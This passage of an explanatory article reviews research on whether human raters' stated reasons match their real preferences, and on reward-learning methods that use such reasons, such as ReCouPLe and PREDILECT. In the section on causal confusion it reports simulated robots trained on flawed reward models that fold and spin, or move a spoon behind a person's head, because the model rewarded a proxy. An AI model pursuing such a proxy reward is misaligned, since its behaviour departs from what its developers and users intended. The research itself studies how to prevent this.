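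The researchers then estimated each person's weights from their choices, allowing for these shortcuts. Only 40% of participants used the full method of weighing the attributes and adding them up, which earlier research had assumed everyone used. The table shows the average correlation between the weights people reported and those estimated from their choices.

| Whose reports | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, different pairs for each person | Films |
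|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Participants who used more than one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Observers guessing someone else's weights | About 0.63 | Not tested | About 0.32 |

These figures are higher than experts expected. Morris and colleagues described the homes studies to 147 people working or trained in decision science, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and none predicted more. Participants were less accurate about their shortcuts. Between 35% and 47% reported the right combination, while guessing would get about 17% right.

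The observers provide the comparison with outsiders that Nisbett and Wilson asked for. Each observer saw all 100 of one participant's choices and could earn a bonus for accuracy, but the participants still knew their own weights better.

Morris and colleagues think introspection is the likely explanation, but they accept that participants may have drawn on other private knowledge, such as knowing they had always hated small homes. This distinction matters less to developers than whether the report is accurate.

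### Whether rating plans is a similar task

Morris and colleagues acknowledge that their design may have "stacked the deck" in favour of accuracy. The table named every attribute the researchers later asked about. Participants had to wait seven seconds before each choice and were told to pay attention to how they were choosing. After 100 similar choices, they had plenty of evidence about their own habits.

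Raters who compare A, B and C get no such table. They have to work out for themselves that B lacks a backup, and they may never think of "number of words" as an attribute. They may also see each kind of plan only once. Morris and colleagues themselves suspect that people are less aware of influences that nobody has stated explicitly.

The participants' reports also differed from raters' stated reasons. Participants described in their own words how they had chosen, but the researchers didn't analyse those descriptions, so the high correlations apply only to ratings on a scale. Those ratings also summarised 100 choices, while a rater's sentence usually explains one. A rater may know that they generally value backups and still be wrong about why they picked one plan over another. Because the studies randomised the order of the options and measured only the nine attributes, they can't show whether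 people would have noticed an influence such as an option's position.

Some rating work is closer to the homes task. Raters who judge hundreds of short plans under guidelines that name three or four criteria might report quite accurately how much weight they give each one. Developers could make the work more similar by showing a table beside each plan with its backups, requests for permission, hours needed and space freed. But the table, like a list of tick-boxes, would also suggest to raters what they should care about.

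## Training AI systems on raters' reasons

If raters can report even roughly what matters to them, developers can train a reward model on those reports as well as on the choices. A choice between two plans carries at most one bit of information, but a rater's reason could show which differences between the plans the model should learn from.

### Accurate predictions, bad behaviour

A reward model can predict choices very well and still reward the wrong thing. In the example of the large red box, the model relies on a feature that merely accompanies what people prefer. This mistake is called *causal confusion*. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes a similar mistake in CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always on the right, so an agent can learn to run right instead of fetching the coin.

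Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied the problem in simulated robots. They used a known reward to generate 52,326 comparisons of trajectories, so the labels reflected the right goal. In one task, a robot arm had to reach a target. The reward model got 96.6% of new comparisons right, but a robot trained on its scores folded its arm and spun. It succeeded only 10% of the time, compared with 82.7% for one trained on the true reward.

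In another task, the robot had to feed a person. Nearly all the example trajectories approached the mouth from the front, so the reward model learned to reward movement in that direction, even past the mouth, and the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head. In both tasks, the reward model scored the bad behaviour higher than the good, so the robots had learned what the model rewarded. Developers who only tested the model on trajectories like the examples wouldn't have noticed the problem.

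The server plans could cause the same problem. If every plan that includes asking the owner is also long, the reward model may learn to reward length, and the agent may then write long plans that don't include asking anyone. Tien and colleagues found that removing irrelevant features from the model's input greatly improved the arm's performance. But developers can only do this if they know which features are irrelevant, and they hope raters' reasons will help identify them.

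### Asking about features

The simplest approach is to ask raters about each feature. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, asked people which of two mushrooms they preferred, and then which colour, which shape and so on. They trained the reward model on both kinds of answer:

loss = (1 − β) × loss on whole mushrooms + β × loss on features

A β of 0.5 worked best, which gives the two parts equal weight.

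They also asked people to say which features mattered, and assumed that any feature a person left out was irrelevant to that choice. Suppose a rater prefers Plan A to Plan B because of its backup. The software copies the pair, swaps the plans' lengths or any combination of features the rater didn't mention, and records that the rater would still prefer the plan with the backup. With five unmentioned features, one answer produces 31 extra comparisons. If the rater cared about length but didn't say so, about half of these comparisons include a swap that could have changed their mind.

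In a study with 36 people, 12 for each type of question, the full method learned a more accurate reward from fewer comparisons than learning from choices alone. The advantage was largest when only a few features mattered. People who wrote descriptions didn't report significantly more frustration, although groups of 12 are too small to rule out a moderate difference.

But the researchers gave participants a formula for how tasty each mushroom was and taught them to calculate it, so the participants weren't expressing their own tastes. Someone who has just applied a formula that includes colour can easily report that colour mattered. The study shows that people can pass on reasons they have been given, which is easier than working out why they prefer a plan.

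### Finding the moment a rater means

A rater who watches a robot and writes "it got too close to people" is probably thinking of a few seconds of the clip. Holk, Marta and Leite (2024), in *PREDILECT*, built a system that tries to find those seconds:

1. The rater chooses between two clips and can explain the choice in a text box.
2. GPT-4 reads the explanation with a list of features, such as speed and distance to people. For each feature the rater mentioned, it records whether the comment was positive or negative, and whether the feature's value was high or low.
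3. Software finds the part of the chosen clip where that feature was highest or lowest.
4. Training raises the reward model's score for moments the rater praised and lowers it for moments they criticised, while still fitting the choices.

The researchers tested this with two groups of people who watched a simulated robot move among three pedestrians towards a star. Each person judged 20 pairs, and only one group could explain its choices. After exclusions, each group had 20 people, for 400 judgements per group. The robot trained with explanations reached a reward of just above 0.8, compared with about 0.6 for the robot trained without them.

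This is the most encouraging result with people's own reasons, but the groups differed in more than the data they supplied. People who expected to explain themselves may have chosen more carefully. The developers also gave the system a list of three relevant features, which could have helped even if the explanations were wrong. To separate these effects, the researchers would have needed a version that highlighted moments using only the list.

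Raters who had a preference explained it 61% of the time. Measured against a human labeller, GPT-4 identified the features in these explanations with 86% accuracy, and 11.5% of its labels were false positives, meaning features the rater hadn't mentioned. Most of its errors still fitted the robot's general goal, which was in GPT-4's instructions. Holk and colleagues find this somewhat reassuring, but it resembles the problem that Nisbett and Wilson described in people. A sensible reason that the rater never gave can enter the training data because it is what someone would be expected to say.

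### Predicting reasons alongside choices

Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, collected reasons as tags instead of free text. People made 350 comparisons between pairs of trajectories from a simulated off-road robot and ticked reasons such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". Training used 90% of the comparisons.

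The reward model is a neural network with two outputs, one for the trajectory's score and one for the reasons a person would tick. Its training minimises:

loss = choice loss + 0.2 × reason loss + 0.001 × smoothness loss

The reason-prediction loss is high when the model predicts the wrong tags. The smoothness loss is high when the rewards are very large or change abruptly from one moment to the next. The reward and tag outputs share the earlier part of the network, so learning to predict "safe clearance" may help the model detect obstacles, but the score need not depend on the reason a person ticked.

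In one comparison, adding the learned human reward to the ordinary task reward raised the robot's success rate from 67.5% to 77.5%. This comparison measures the benefit of human feedback as a whole, not the benefit of reasons. A second comparison separates the parts of that feedback. The weight in the table is how much the human reward counted relative to the task reward. The last two columns show how often three annotators preferred the robot's trajectories when they didn't know which version had produced them.

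| What trained the reward model | Success, weight 0.1 | Success, weight 0.2 | Preferred, weight 0.1 | Preferred, weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices | 66.7% | 65.0% | 33.1% | 23.1% |
| Choices and reasons | 73.3% | 68.3% | 65.4% | 66.6% |
| Choices and smoothness | 75.0% | 81.7% | 68.3% | 81.8% |
| All three | 78.3% | 73.3% | 67.2% | 80.0% |

Adding reasons to choices alone helped a lot, but adding the smoothness term, which needs no information from people, helped at least as much. With that term in place, adding reasons raised success by about 3 points at one weight, lowered it by about 8 at the other, and hardly changed the annotators' preferences. It did keep the robot slightly further from obstacles on average. Most of the apparent benefit of reasons could therefore also be gained by making the reward model more stable.

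### How ReCouPLe separates the reason from the rest

Hwang and colleagues' method, ReCouPLe, goes further and makes the reward model attribute each choice to the stated reason. It represents everything as a list of numbers. A neural network, which is the only part that learns, turns each trajectory into a list φ. A fixed language model turns the task description into a list θ and the rater's reason into a list ψ. The reward is the dot product of φ and θ, which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results:

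r = φ · θ

A list of numbers can also be drawn as an arrow. ReCouPLe splits the trajectory's arrow into a part that points along the reason's arrow and a part at right angles to it:

φ∥ = ((φ · ψ) / |ψ|²) × ψ

φ⊥ = φ − φ∥

Here |ψ| is the length of the reason's arrow. The reward splits in the same way:

r = r∥ + r⊥, where r∥ = φ∥ · θ and r⊥ = φ⊥ · θ

If the rater's reason is "the cube is larger", r∥ should capture the reward for handling the larger cube, and r⊥ should capture everything else, including colour. Training combines three losses.

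**Reason loss.** This is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, but it uses only r∥, so the stated reason has to account for the choice:

reason loss = −[y × ln P∥(A over B) + (1 − y) × ln P∥(B over A)]

**Consistency loss.** This stops the rest of the trajectory from explaining the choice. The strict version penalises any difference in r⊥:

equality loss = (r⊥(A) − r⊥(B))²

The looser version only asks for the reason to explain more of the choice than everything else does. If Δ∥ is r∥(A) − r∥(B) and Δ⊥ is r⊥(A) − r⊥(B), then:

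S = exp(Δ∥) / (exp(Δ∥) + exp(Δ⊥))

inequality loss = −[y × ln S + (1 − y) × ln(1 − S)] + ordinary choice loss on r

**Ratio loss.** This keeps the model from putting the whole reward into r∥. It applies when the share of r∥ exceeds a limit α, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero:

ratio loss = max(0, |r∥| / (|r∥| + |r⊥| + ε) − α)

The total loss is the reason loss plus weighted amounts of the ratio loss and one of the two consistency losses. Hwang and colleagues recommend the strict consistency loss when a few reasons explain most choices, and the looser one when many reasons are plausible and the options differ in other ways that matter. The server plans seem closer to the second case.

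### Results when every reason is correct

To test ReCouPLe, the researchers built simulated tasks in which a robot must handle the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube in the picking task was always red. They then swapped the colours and checked how often the reward model still scored the right trajectory higher. The four-task column averages the results for picking, placing, pushing and pulling.

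| Training | Pick, two tasks | Place, two tasks | Average, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices, each task separately | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Choices, all tasks together | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| ReCouPLe, strict version | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| ReCouPLe, looser version | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

The strict version made a large difference in the two-task setting. It still scored 0.78 on picking when only a quarter of the pairs had reasons, and 0.77 when half did. If this holds for plans, developers could collect reasons for a minority of pairs and spend more effort on each.

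With four tasks, the strict version's average advantage over choices alone was only about 1.5 percentage points, perhaps because the extra tasks provided some of the same information as the reasons. But when the model had to learn from camera images instead of a list of cube sizes, colours and positions, the strict version averaged 0.99 across the four tasks, compared with 0.71 for choices alone.

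The main limitation of these tests is that software, not people, supplied the reasons. It labelled every trajectory with the larger cube as preferred and attached the sentence "the cube is larger", so the reason was guaranteed to be correct. Hwang and colleagues say they assume that reasons are reliable and acknowledge that real ones may be noisy. Their results show that a reward model can make good use of true reasons, but not whether it can do the same with raters' reasons.

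### When the rater names the wrong feature

An example shows what could go wrong. Suppose Plan A scores 2 for safety and 3 for brevity. Plan B scores 1 for safety and 0 for brevity, because its two steps take many words to describe. If each feature has a weight of 1, A's total is 5 and B's is 1. A rater chooses A.

If the model learned from this choice alone, the weight on brevity would rise three times as fast as the weight on safety, because the brevity gap is 3 and the safety gap is 1. Now suppose the rater writes "A is safer" and the developers use the strict version of ReCouPLe:

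| | Plan A | Plan B | Gap | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (r∥) | 2 | 1 | 1 | Widens the gap |
| Brevity (r⊥) | 3 | 0 | 3 | Shrinks the gap, with an initial penalty of 3² = 9 |

Training on the rater's stated reason corrects a serious mistake if safety did decide the choice, but if brevity decided it, the added reason teaches the system to discount the true cause, and learning from the choice alone was closer to the truth. The loss is the same in both cases, so nothing in the training shows which has happened.

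The model would then make bad predictions about new plans. For example, if training leaves a weight of 1 on safety and 0 on brevity, the model gives a safe but wordy plan (safety 2, brevity 0) a 73% chance of being chosen over a riskier but short one (safety 1, brevity 3). A rater who goes by brevity would choose the short one.

False reasons from some raters can distort the whole model. Suppose 100 raters choose plan A over plan B, 60 for its safety and 40 for its brevity. The developers fit one weight per feature, count the reason and equality losses equally, and leave out the ratio loss. If everyone reports faithfully, brevity accounts for about 33% of A's predicted lead over B. If 85 raters write "safety" and 15 write "brevity", brevity's share falls to about 5%. Collecting more reasons wouldn't help if the new raters misreported theirs in the same way.

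Hwang and colleagues varied the reasons in a second set of simulated tasks. For each choice, the software picked a reason at random, favouring those that had contributed more to the choice. With the gaps above, it would pick brevity 88% of the time and safety 12%. This imitates people who sometimes mention a lesser influence. But raters who confabulate are likely to favour whichever reason sounds most sensible, so here they might name safety far more often than 12% of the time.

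### When a false reason does harm

As with the rater who chose by position, a rater who writes "A is safer" but chose A for another reason misleads developers who want to predict people's choices. The stated reason may still suit developers who want a cautious agent, because the rater has in effect labelled a good feature of the plan. But training on stated reasons can discard a sensible objection. For example, a rater may find a forty-step plan too fussy to supervise but write "less safe".

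The label helps only if it is true of the plan. Suppose a rater picks a short, risky plan over a long, safe one, again because of its length, and writes "safer". The reason loss now requires the riskier plan to score higher on safety. ReCouPLe's trajectory network can satisfy this by treating short plans as safe, which would corrupt the feature the developers care about. Developers could catch some of these cases by checking whether each reason is true of the plan, which is much easier than finding out why the rater chose it.

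### Experiments with bad reasons

Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, trained language models on deliberately bad reasons, but a language model had written the originals. They started with pairs of chat replies, gave a model the preferred reply in each pair, and had it explain the preference. They then trained models to favour the preferred replies and to reproduce the explanations:

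loss = preference loss − γ × ln P(explanation, given the two replies and the choice)

Here γ sets how much the explanations count. The preference loss comes from direct preference optimisation, so there is no separate reward model.

Explanations made training more efficient. On one dataset, models trained with explanations needed about 3,000 pairs to reach the win rate that models trained without them reached with about 9,000, as judged by GPT-4o. Explanations also shortened the models' replies, which averaged 364 characters with them and 2,021 without. The researchers noticed that replies became much shorter when explanations mentioned conciseness, so a stated reason can affect a model's behaviour well beyond the choice it was given for.

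These explanations helped even though the model that wrote them hadn't made the choices and had no inside information about why anyone preferred a reply. This suggests that reasons can be useful in training because they describe the options well, whether or not they accurately report why raters chose as they did.

The researchers then shuffled the explanations so that each one belonged to a different pair. The model trained on these won less than 1% of comparisons against the model trained on the originals, and lost 99%. When they instead reversed the meaning of the explanations, the resulting model won 10% and lost 87%.

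Just and colleagues didn't compare these models with one trained without explanations, which would show whether bad reasons are worse than none. But the model trained on the original explanations beat the one trained without any about 60% of the time, which allows a rough estimate. If win rates follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the model trained without explanations would beat the one trained on reversed explanations about 85% of the time, and the one trained on shuffled explanations almost always. So training on bad reasons was probably much worse than training on none.

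This may exaggerate the danger for reward models. The same network writes the explanations and the replies, so learning to write irrelevant explanations could spoil its replies too, whereas a reward model doesn't write anything. Raters' false reasons are also rarely as obviously bad as shuffled explanations. A reason such as "A is safer" fits the plan and supports the choice, so it is less disruptive but harder to find.

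There is some evidence about people's imperfect reasons, but it comes from reading comprehension. *What to Learn, and How* (Carton, Kanoria and Tan, 2021) used passages in which people had marked the sentences needed to judge an answer. A trained model was right 68% of the time with the full passage and 74% with only the marked sentences. For about 7% of passages, though, it was right with the full text and wrong with only the marked sentences.

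Carton and colleagues also found that removing about 40% of the marked words eliminated the benefit, while adding the same number of irrelevant words did much less harm. If preference training works similarly, incomplete reasons would do more harm than reasons with irrelevant details. That would be a problem for Peng and colleagues' method and the strict version of ReCouPLe, which both treat whatever a rater leaves out as irrelevant. But these markings show where the evidence for an answer is, not why someone preferred an option, and the researchers altered them only when testing an already trained model.

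A direct test would use plans and real raters. Developers could vary the safeguards and length of each plan, as in the single-feature test, and then train four reward models on the same choices: one without reasons, one with the raters' own reasons, one with reasons guessed by people who hadn't made the choices, and one with shuffled reasons. The most useful test pairs would compare a safer, longer plan with a less safe, shorter one. If the guessed reasons worked as well as the raters' own, the benefit would come from common sense about plans, and developers could get it without asking raters for their reasons.

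## Whether an AI system should share its raters' reasons

Developers might stop asking raters why they chose if reasons guessed by outsiders trained a reward model as well as raters' own reasons did. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue in *We Need Practical AI Alignment Methods to Mirror Human Reasoning* that many people want more from a system than good choices. They say people often need AI that reasons as they would with enough time and information, and that truthfully tells them how it reached a decision. Critics reply that a system only needs to choose well.

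### Whether matching choices is enough

A system can match a rater's choices between familiar plans and still choose differently between new ones. Suppose a rater wants a backup, doesn't care how many copies the agent makes, and dislikes delay. The developers fit a reward model that adds 2 points for each copy and subtracts 1 for each hour. As long as every plan makes one copy or none, the model predicts the rater perfectly. Then the agent proposes Plans D and E:

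| | Plan D: one copy, one hour | Plan E: five copies, six hours |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model (2 points per copy) | 2 − 1 = 1 | 10 − 6 = 4 |
| Rater (2 points for any backup) | 2 − 1 = 1 | 2 − 6 = −4 |

The model picks E, which the rater would reject. If the rater had written "one copy is enough", and had actually chosen for that reason, the developers could have avoided the mistake.

The other main argument for matching raters' reasons is that people want a true account of decisions that affect them. A patient who doesn't get a kidney can only challenge the decision if they know how the hospital made it. But an account can be true even if it describes a method no human would use. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues reply that people probably find familiar reasoning easier to follow, but accept that nobody has tested this directly.

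There are several reasons for doubt. If raters invent their reasons, a system trained on those reasons will copy what sounds sensible to raters. Raters may also all choose Plan A for different reasons, leaving no single line of reasoning to copy. And the system may have better reasons than theirs. An agent that has read every file can keep one because it is a signed contract, while a rater can only guess from the file's age. The position paper accepts that unfamiliar methods sometimes catch errors people miss and that many uses of AI don't require human-like reasoning, but it argues that some people won't hand over high-stakes decisions to a system without such reasoning.

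### A survey on AI that reasons like people

To find out what people want, the researchers recruited 150 people in the United States through Prolific, and excluded eight who had finished unusually quickly or slowly. Participants read about three imaginary systems:

- Process-hidden AI can't accurately say how it reached its decision.
- Machine-reasoning AI explains itself accurately, but its reasoning can feel foreign and is very different from the participant's own.
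- Human-reasoning AI explains itself accurately, and its reasoning mirrors "how a thoughtful, informed person would approach the problem".

The researchers told participants to assume that all three systems were equally accurate. 86.6% said they could imagine a scenario in which they would prefer human-reasoning AI, though a single scenario was enough for a yes. Participants then chose a system for each of 16 uses. A statistically significant majority chose human-reasoning AI for five of them, including advice on moral dilemmas, medical allocation, bail and military targeting. More people favoured machine reasoning for software faults, investment risk and card fraud.

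The survey also covered two life-and-death cases in more detail. In one, participants imagined buying a self-driving car that might have to choose whom to protect in an unavoidable crash. In the other, they imagined running a hospital that used AI to allocate kidneys when it was short of staff. Over 25% of participants said it was essential that the AI decide as they would if they had enough time and information, and another 25% said this was very desirable. Most said accuracy was essential.

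Participants also ranked six systems for each case. They ranked human-reasoning AI that they could understand and modify first, the same system without the ability to modify it second, and machine-reasoning AI that they could understand and modify third. So human-like reasoning seems to have mattered more to them than being able to modify the system. But both human-reasoning systems were easy to understand, so we can't tell from the ranking whether people would accept a more confusing explanation in exchange for more human-like reasoning.

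Higher stakes made similar reasoning more important to people's trust, but only by 0.37 points on a scale from 0 to 5. The increase was 0.80 for a clear explanation and 0.76 for correcting the participant's own errors and biases.

### Wanting shared reasoning and being able to supply it

The descriptions may have favoured human-reasoning AI because it was the only system described as thoughtful and informed. Participants couldn't choose one that was thoughtful but unfamiliar. The assumption of equal accuracy also removed a trade-off that developers may face.

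Even without these problems, the survey would only show what people want from AI. Participants didn't have to choose between two plans and explain why, so the results can't show that people could explain such choices accurately. Someone may want a car to share their values in a crash without knowing what decides their own choices. Over half of participants also considered it essential or very desirable that the AI correct errors they would be prone to make. They seem to want an improved version of their own reasoning, which a rater's quick sentence about Plan A may not provide.

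Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues accept that people can misreport their reasoning, and suggest checking reports against eye movements, the order in which people look up information, and choices between options that differ in features people said were important. They also claim that self-reports are more accurate than many other ways of learning how people reason. But the review they cite compares self-reports with implicit measures, such as reaction-time tests of attitudes, so it doesn't show that reasons are more accurate than choices. The studies in which people reported how much they cared about features of rental homes are better support, although their tasks made accurate reports easier.

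A false report can still be useful if it describes how someone would like to decide. In the researchers' example, a hiring manager says she values educational diversity, but her choices strongly favour graduates of elite universities. They suggest showing her the conflict and asking whether to change the model or the decision. If she chooses to put diversity first, the system will follow a principle she endorses rather than the reasoning behind her past choices.

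### Kidney choices repeated over two weeks

Copying people's choices is also difficult, because they don't always make the same choice twice. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) repeatedly asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain, how many people depended on them and how long they had waited. Participants judged 60 pairs per session in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six of the pairs appeared in every session. In the larger of their two studies, the researchers recruited 82 people and analysed responses from the 52 who answered at least half the questions.

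The researchers measured stability as the share of a person's answers to a pair that favoured the patient they chose more often. In the larger study, average stability was at least 99% for three pairs on which nearly everyone agreed, and between 85.8% and 87.9% for three contested pairs. The lowest possible score is 50%, and someone who answered the same pair 20 times by tossing a coin would average about 59%. If a person's stability on a pair is 86%, two randomly chosen answers from them will match about 76% of the time.

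Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the changes. Participants had to confirm each choice, and they went back in fewer than 2% of cases. On contested pairs, they also took longer over answers that differed from their usual choice. Their choices were least stable when the two patients scored nearly equal under the participant's own estimated weights.

Someone can change their choice without changing what they care about. A participant might pick one patient on Monday because she has a child, and the other on Friday because he would gain ten more years of life. Both reasons could be faithful, but a system that treated each as the participant's general rule would draw opposite conclusions from them.

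Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for 5.76 million possible pairs. Models from two sessions with the same person agreed on 79.6% of pairs on average, while models of two different people agreed on 73.4%. The gap would probably be larger with equal amounts of data, because each session model learned from only about 60 answers, while the models of different people used all of each person's sessions. Even for a simulated person who always followed the same rules, models from different sessions agreed on only 88.6% of pairs.

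The researchers take the difference between 79.6% and 88.6% as evidence that people change how they decide from one session to the next. Guessing on close pairs could also explain some of the difference.

### What people said in interviews

Some of the same researchers then interviewed 20 people in the United States, asking them to explain such choices (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025, *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*). Each person compared three pairs of patients, including two of the contested pairs from the earlier study.

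Half of the participants described rules that a simple weighted sum can't represent. One counted dependants only as present or absent, because losing a parent would cause enormous suffering whether there was one child or two. Some considered waiting time only once it reached about five years, after hearing that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average. Others thought children should matter only if they were young. These rules resemble "one copy is enough" in the backup example, and a model that gives every extra child or year the same weight would not capture them.

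Four people changed their minds about a feature while explaining their views. One said that a patient's future working hours shouldn't matter, but then used them as a sign of quality of life. In such cases, people may have formed their preferences partly by explaining them.

Participants also struggled to describe their overall method. Many said they gave features different weights, but they could only say which features mattered more, not by how much. They often confused how they had chosen with the policy they would recommend. The interview may have encouraged this confusion, because participants had to imagine they were on a hospital committee designing rules for future decisions.

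Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't check what people said against considerations they left out. Three choices per person are too few for that, but the developers could test a stated rule about children by varying the number of children across many pairs of patients. If someone considers only whether a patient has children, a first child should affect that person's choices and a second should not. If the second child kept changing their choices, the stated rule would be wrong or incomplete, and the simple model might be closer to the truth.

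### What raters are for

How much a false reason matters depends on why developers ask raters at all. Coyne distinguishes three roles:

- In the *extension* model, raters apply the developers' own judgement to cases the developers don't have time to judge. OpenAI's InstructGPT project described its aim this way, and tended to reject applicants who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time.
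- In the *evidence* model, raters help developers find out a fact or what a community believes or prefers.
- In the *authority* model, raters have a right to decide because they represent the public. Coyne adds that the developers probably have to consent to this.

Each role calls for different raters and different checks:

| Role | Whom to recruit | How to check their answers | What disagreement suggests |
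|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the developers would | Compare them with the developers' answers | Some raters have misjudged what the developers want |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | See whether raters agree | Some raters are wrong |
| Evidence about a community | A representative group, or people who know its views | Don't require agreement | The community is divided |
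| Authority | A random, representative group | Don't require agreement | The group needs a fair way to decide, such as a majority vote |

### A false reason in each role

Coyne doesn't discuss written reasons, but the three roles have different implications for them. One example is the rater who chose Plan A because it was on the left and wrote "A is safer".

If raters judge plans on the developers' behalf, a vote for plan A is correct when the developers would also have chosen A, even if the rater's stated reason is false. But a rater who chose A because it was on the left may choose B when B is on the left. The developers can detect this by including pairs they have already judged, and they can overrule any vote.

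If developers use raters' votes as evidence of which plan is less likely to lose a file, a false reason can make them too confident. Suppose they start with even odds, and a rater who compares the plans' safety picks the safer one 80% of the time. One such rater's vote for A makes the odds 4 to 1 that A is safer, and three independent votes make them 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1. If two of the three raters chose by position instead, their votes add nothing and the odds are still 4 to 1. Developers who believe all three reasons will be over 98% sure that A is safer when they should be 80% sure.

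A vote can still be some evidence of which plan is safer when the rater's stated reason isn't the real one. If a rater chose a plan because it was longer, and longer plans are safer 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 to 1 that the chosen plan is safer. The strength of the evidence depends on how well the rater's actual reason predicts safety, whatever they wrote.

Votes should be weighed differently if the developers want to know what owners of small firms prefer. A choice based on a plan's position is still uninformative. But suppose an owner picks Plan B because Plan A seems too fussy, then writes "B frees more space". The vote deserves full weight because it expresses a real preference. The stated reason is misleading, though, and a system that learned from it might choose an even fussier plan that frees more space.

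If raters have the authority to decide, each vote counts regardless of the voter's reasons, as in an election. Developers who discounted votes because the explanations seemed suspicious would be taking back a decision they had handed over. They also can't assume that a group that chose plan A over plan B has adopted a general rule, such as putting safety before speed. Before applying such a rule to new plans, they should ask the group to vote on it. Coyne describes a similar approach, Collective Constitutional AI, in which a representative body chooses the principles that a language model applies.

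Coyne recommends dividing a decision into separate questions and choosing the appropriate role for each. In kidney allocation, how many years a transplant would add is a medical question, so the system should treat raters' answers as evidence and use the best medical reasoning available, even if it is unfamiliar to them. Reasonable people disagree about whether a patient's children should count, so there is a case for letting a representative group decide. The group should probably vote more than once, since raters in Boerstler and colleagues' study split 52.9% to 47.1% on one of the contested pairs, and a second vote could easily go the other way. The system should then follow the rule the group adopts, even if its members supported it for different reasons.
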